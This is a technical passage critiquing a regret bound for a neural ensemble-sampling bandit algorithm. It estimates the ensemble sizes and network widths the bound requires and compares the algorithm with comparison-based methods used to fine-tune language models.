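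4. Train each network on its own noisy data, with a penalty on distance from the initial weights.

The noise creates disagreement that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose there are K options, the same in every round, and the ensemble size m is at least of order K · log T + log(1/δ). If the networks are also wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the regret over T rounds is at most

Õ( d̃^(3/2) · √T ),

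where d̃ is the effective dimension, here divided by a logarithmic factor.

For 16 options and 20,000 rounds, K · log T is about 160, not far from the 100 ensemble members that Asghari and colleagues use. But a language model gets a new prompt each round. If we count 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts as separate options, K is 320,000 and, with the hidden constant set to 1, the ensemble needs about 3 million networks.

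The bound is √d̃ times the d̃√T bounds for earlier neural algorithms that use confidence bounds or Thompson sampling. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra factor to each network keeping its old noise instead of drawing new noise every round, which saves computation but makes the noise harder to control in the proof. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove the factor.

The theorem also relies on the neural tangent kernel and, like the proofs for neural dueling bandits, requires every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to exceed a positive constant. For a fixed penalty weight, the required width grows at least as fast as T¹³. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means a width of at least about 10⁵⁶ for 20,000 rounds and 10⁵² for 10,000 rounds. Sun and colleagues used networks of width 20 in their own neural experiments, which ran for 10,000 rounds.

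The eigenvalue condition also weakens the bound. With a fixed list of options, d̃ approaches K as T grows, so the bound approaches order K^(3/2) · √T. A standard bandit algorithm that treats the options as unrelated has regret of order √(K·T), up to logarithmic factors. For long runs, the theorem therefore shows no benefit from the network's ability to generalize across options.

A second theorem in the paper covers generalized linear models and does not require a wide network. Its regret bound is of order d^(3/2) · √T + d⁴, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, the d⁴ term alone is about 3 × 10¹⁴. With the same number of features and at least 4,096 options, the ensemble needs about 40,000 members for 20,000 rounds.

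Neural-ES also differs from the algorithm of Asghari and colleagues in that it receives numerical rewards and picks the option that one random network ranks highest. Their algorithm receives comparisons, queries the most uncertain pair, and keeps changing the features that its heads use. The 2024 version of double Thompson sampling is closer to the theorem because it chooses responses with randomly drawn members and keeps the features frozen, but it still learns from comparisons and receives changing prompts.
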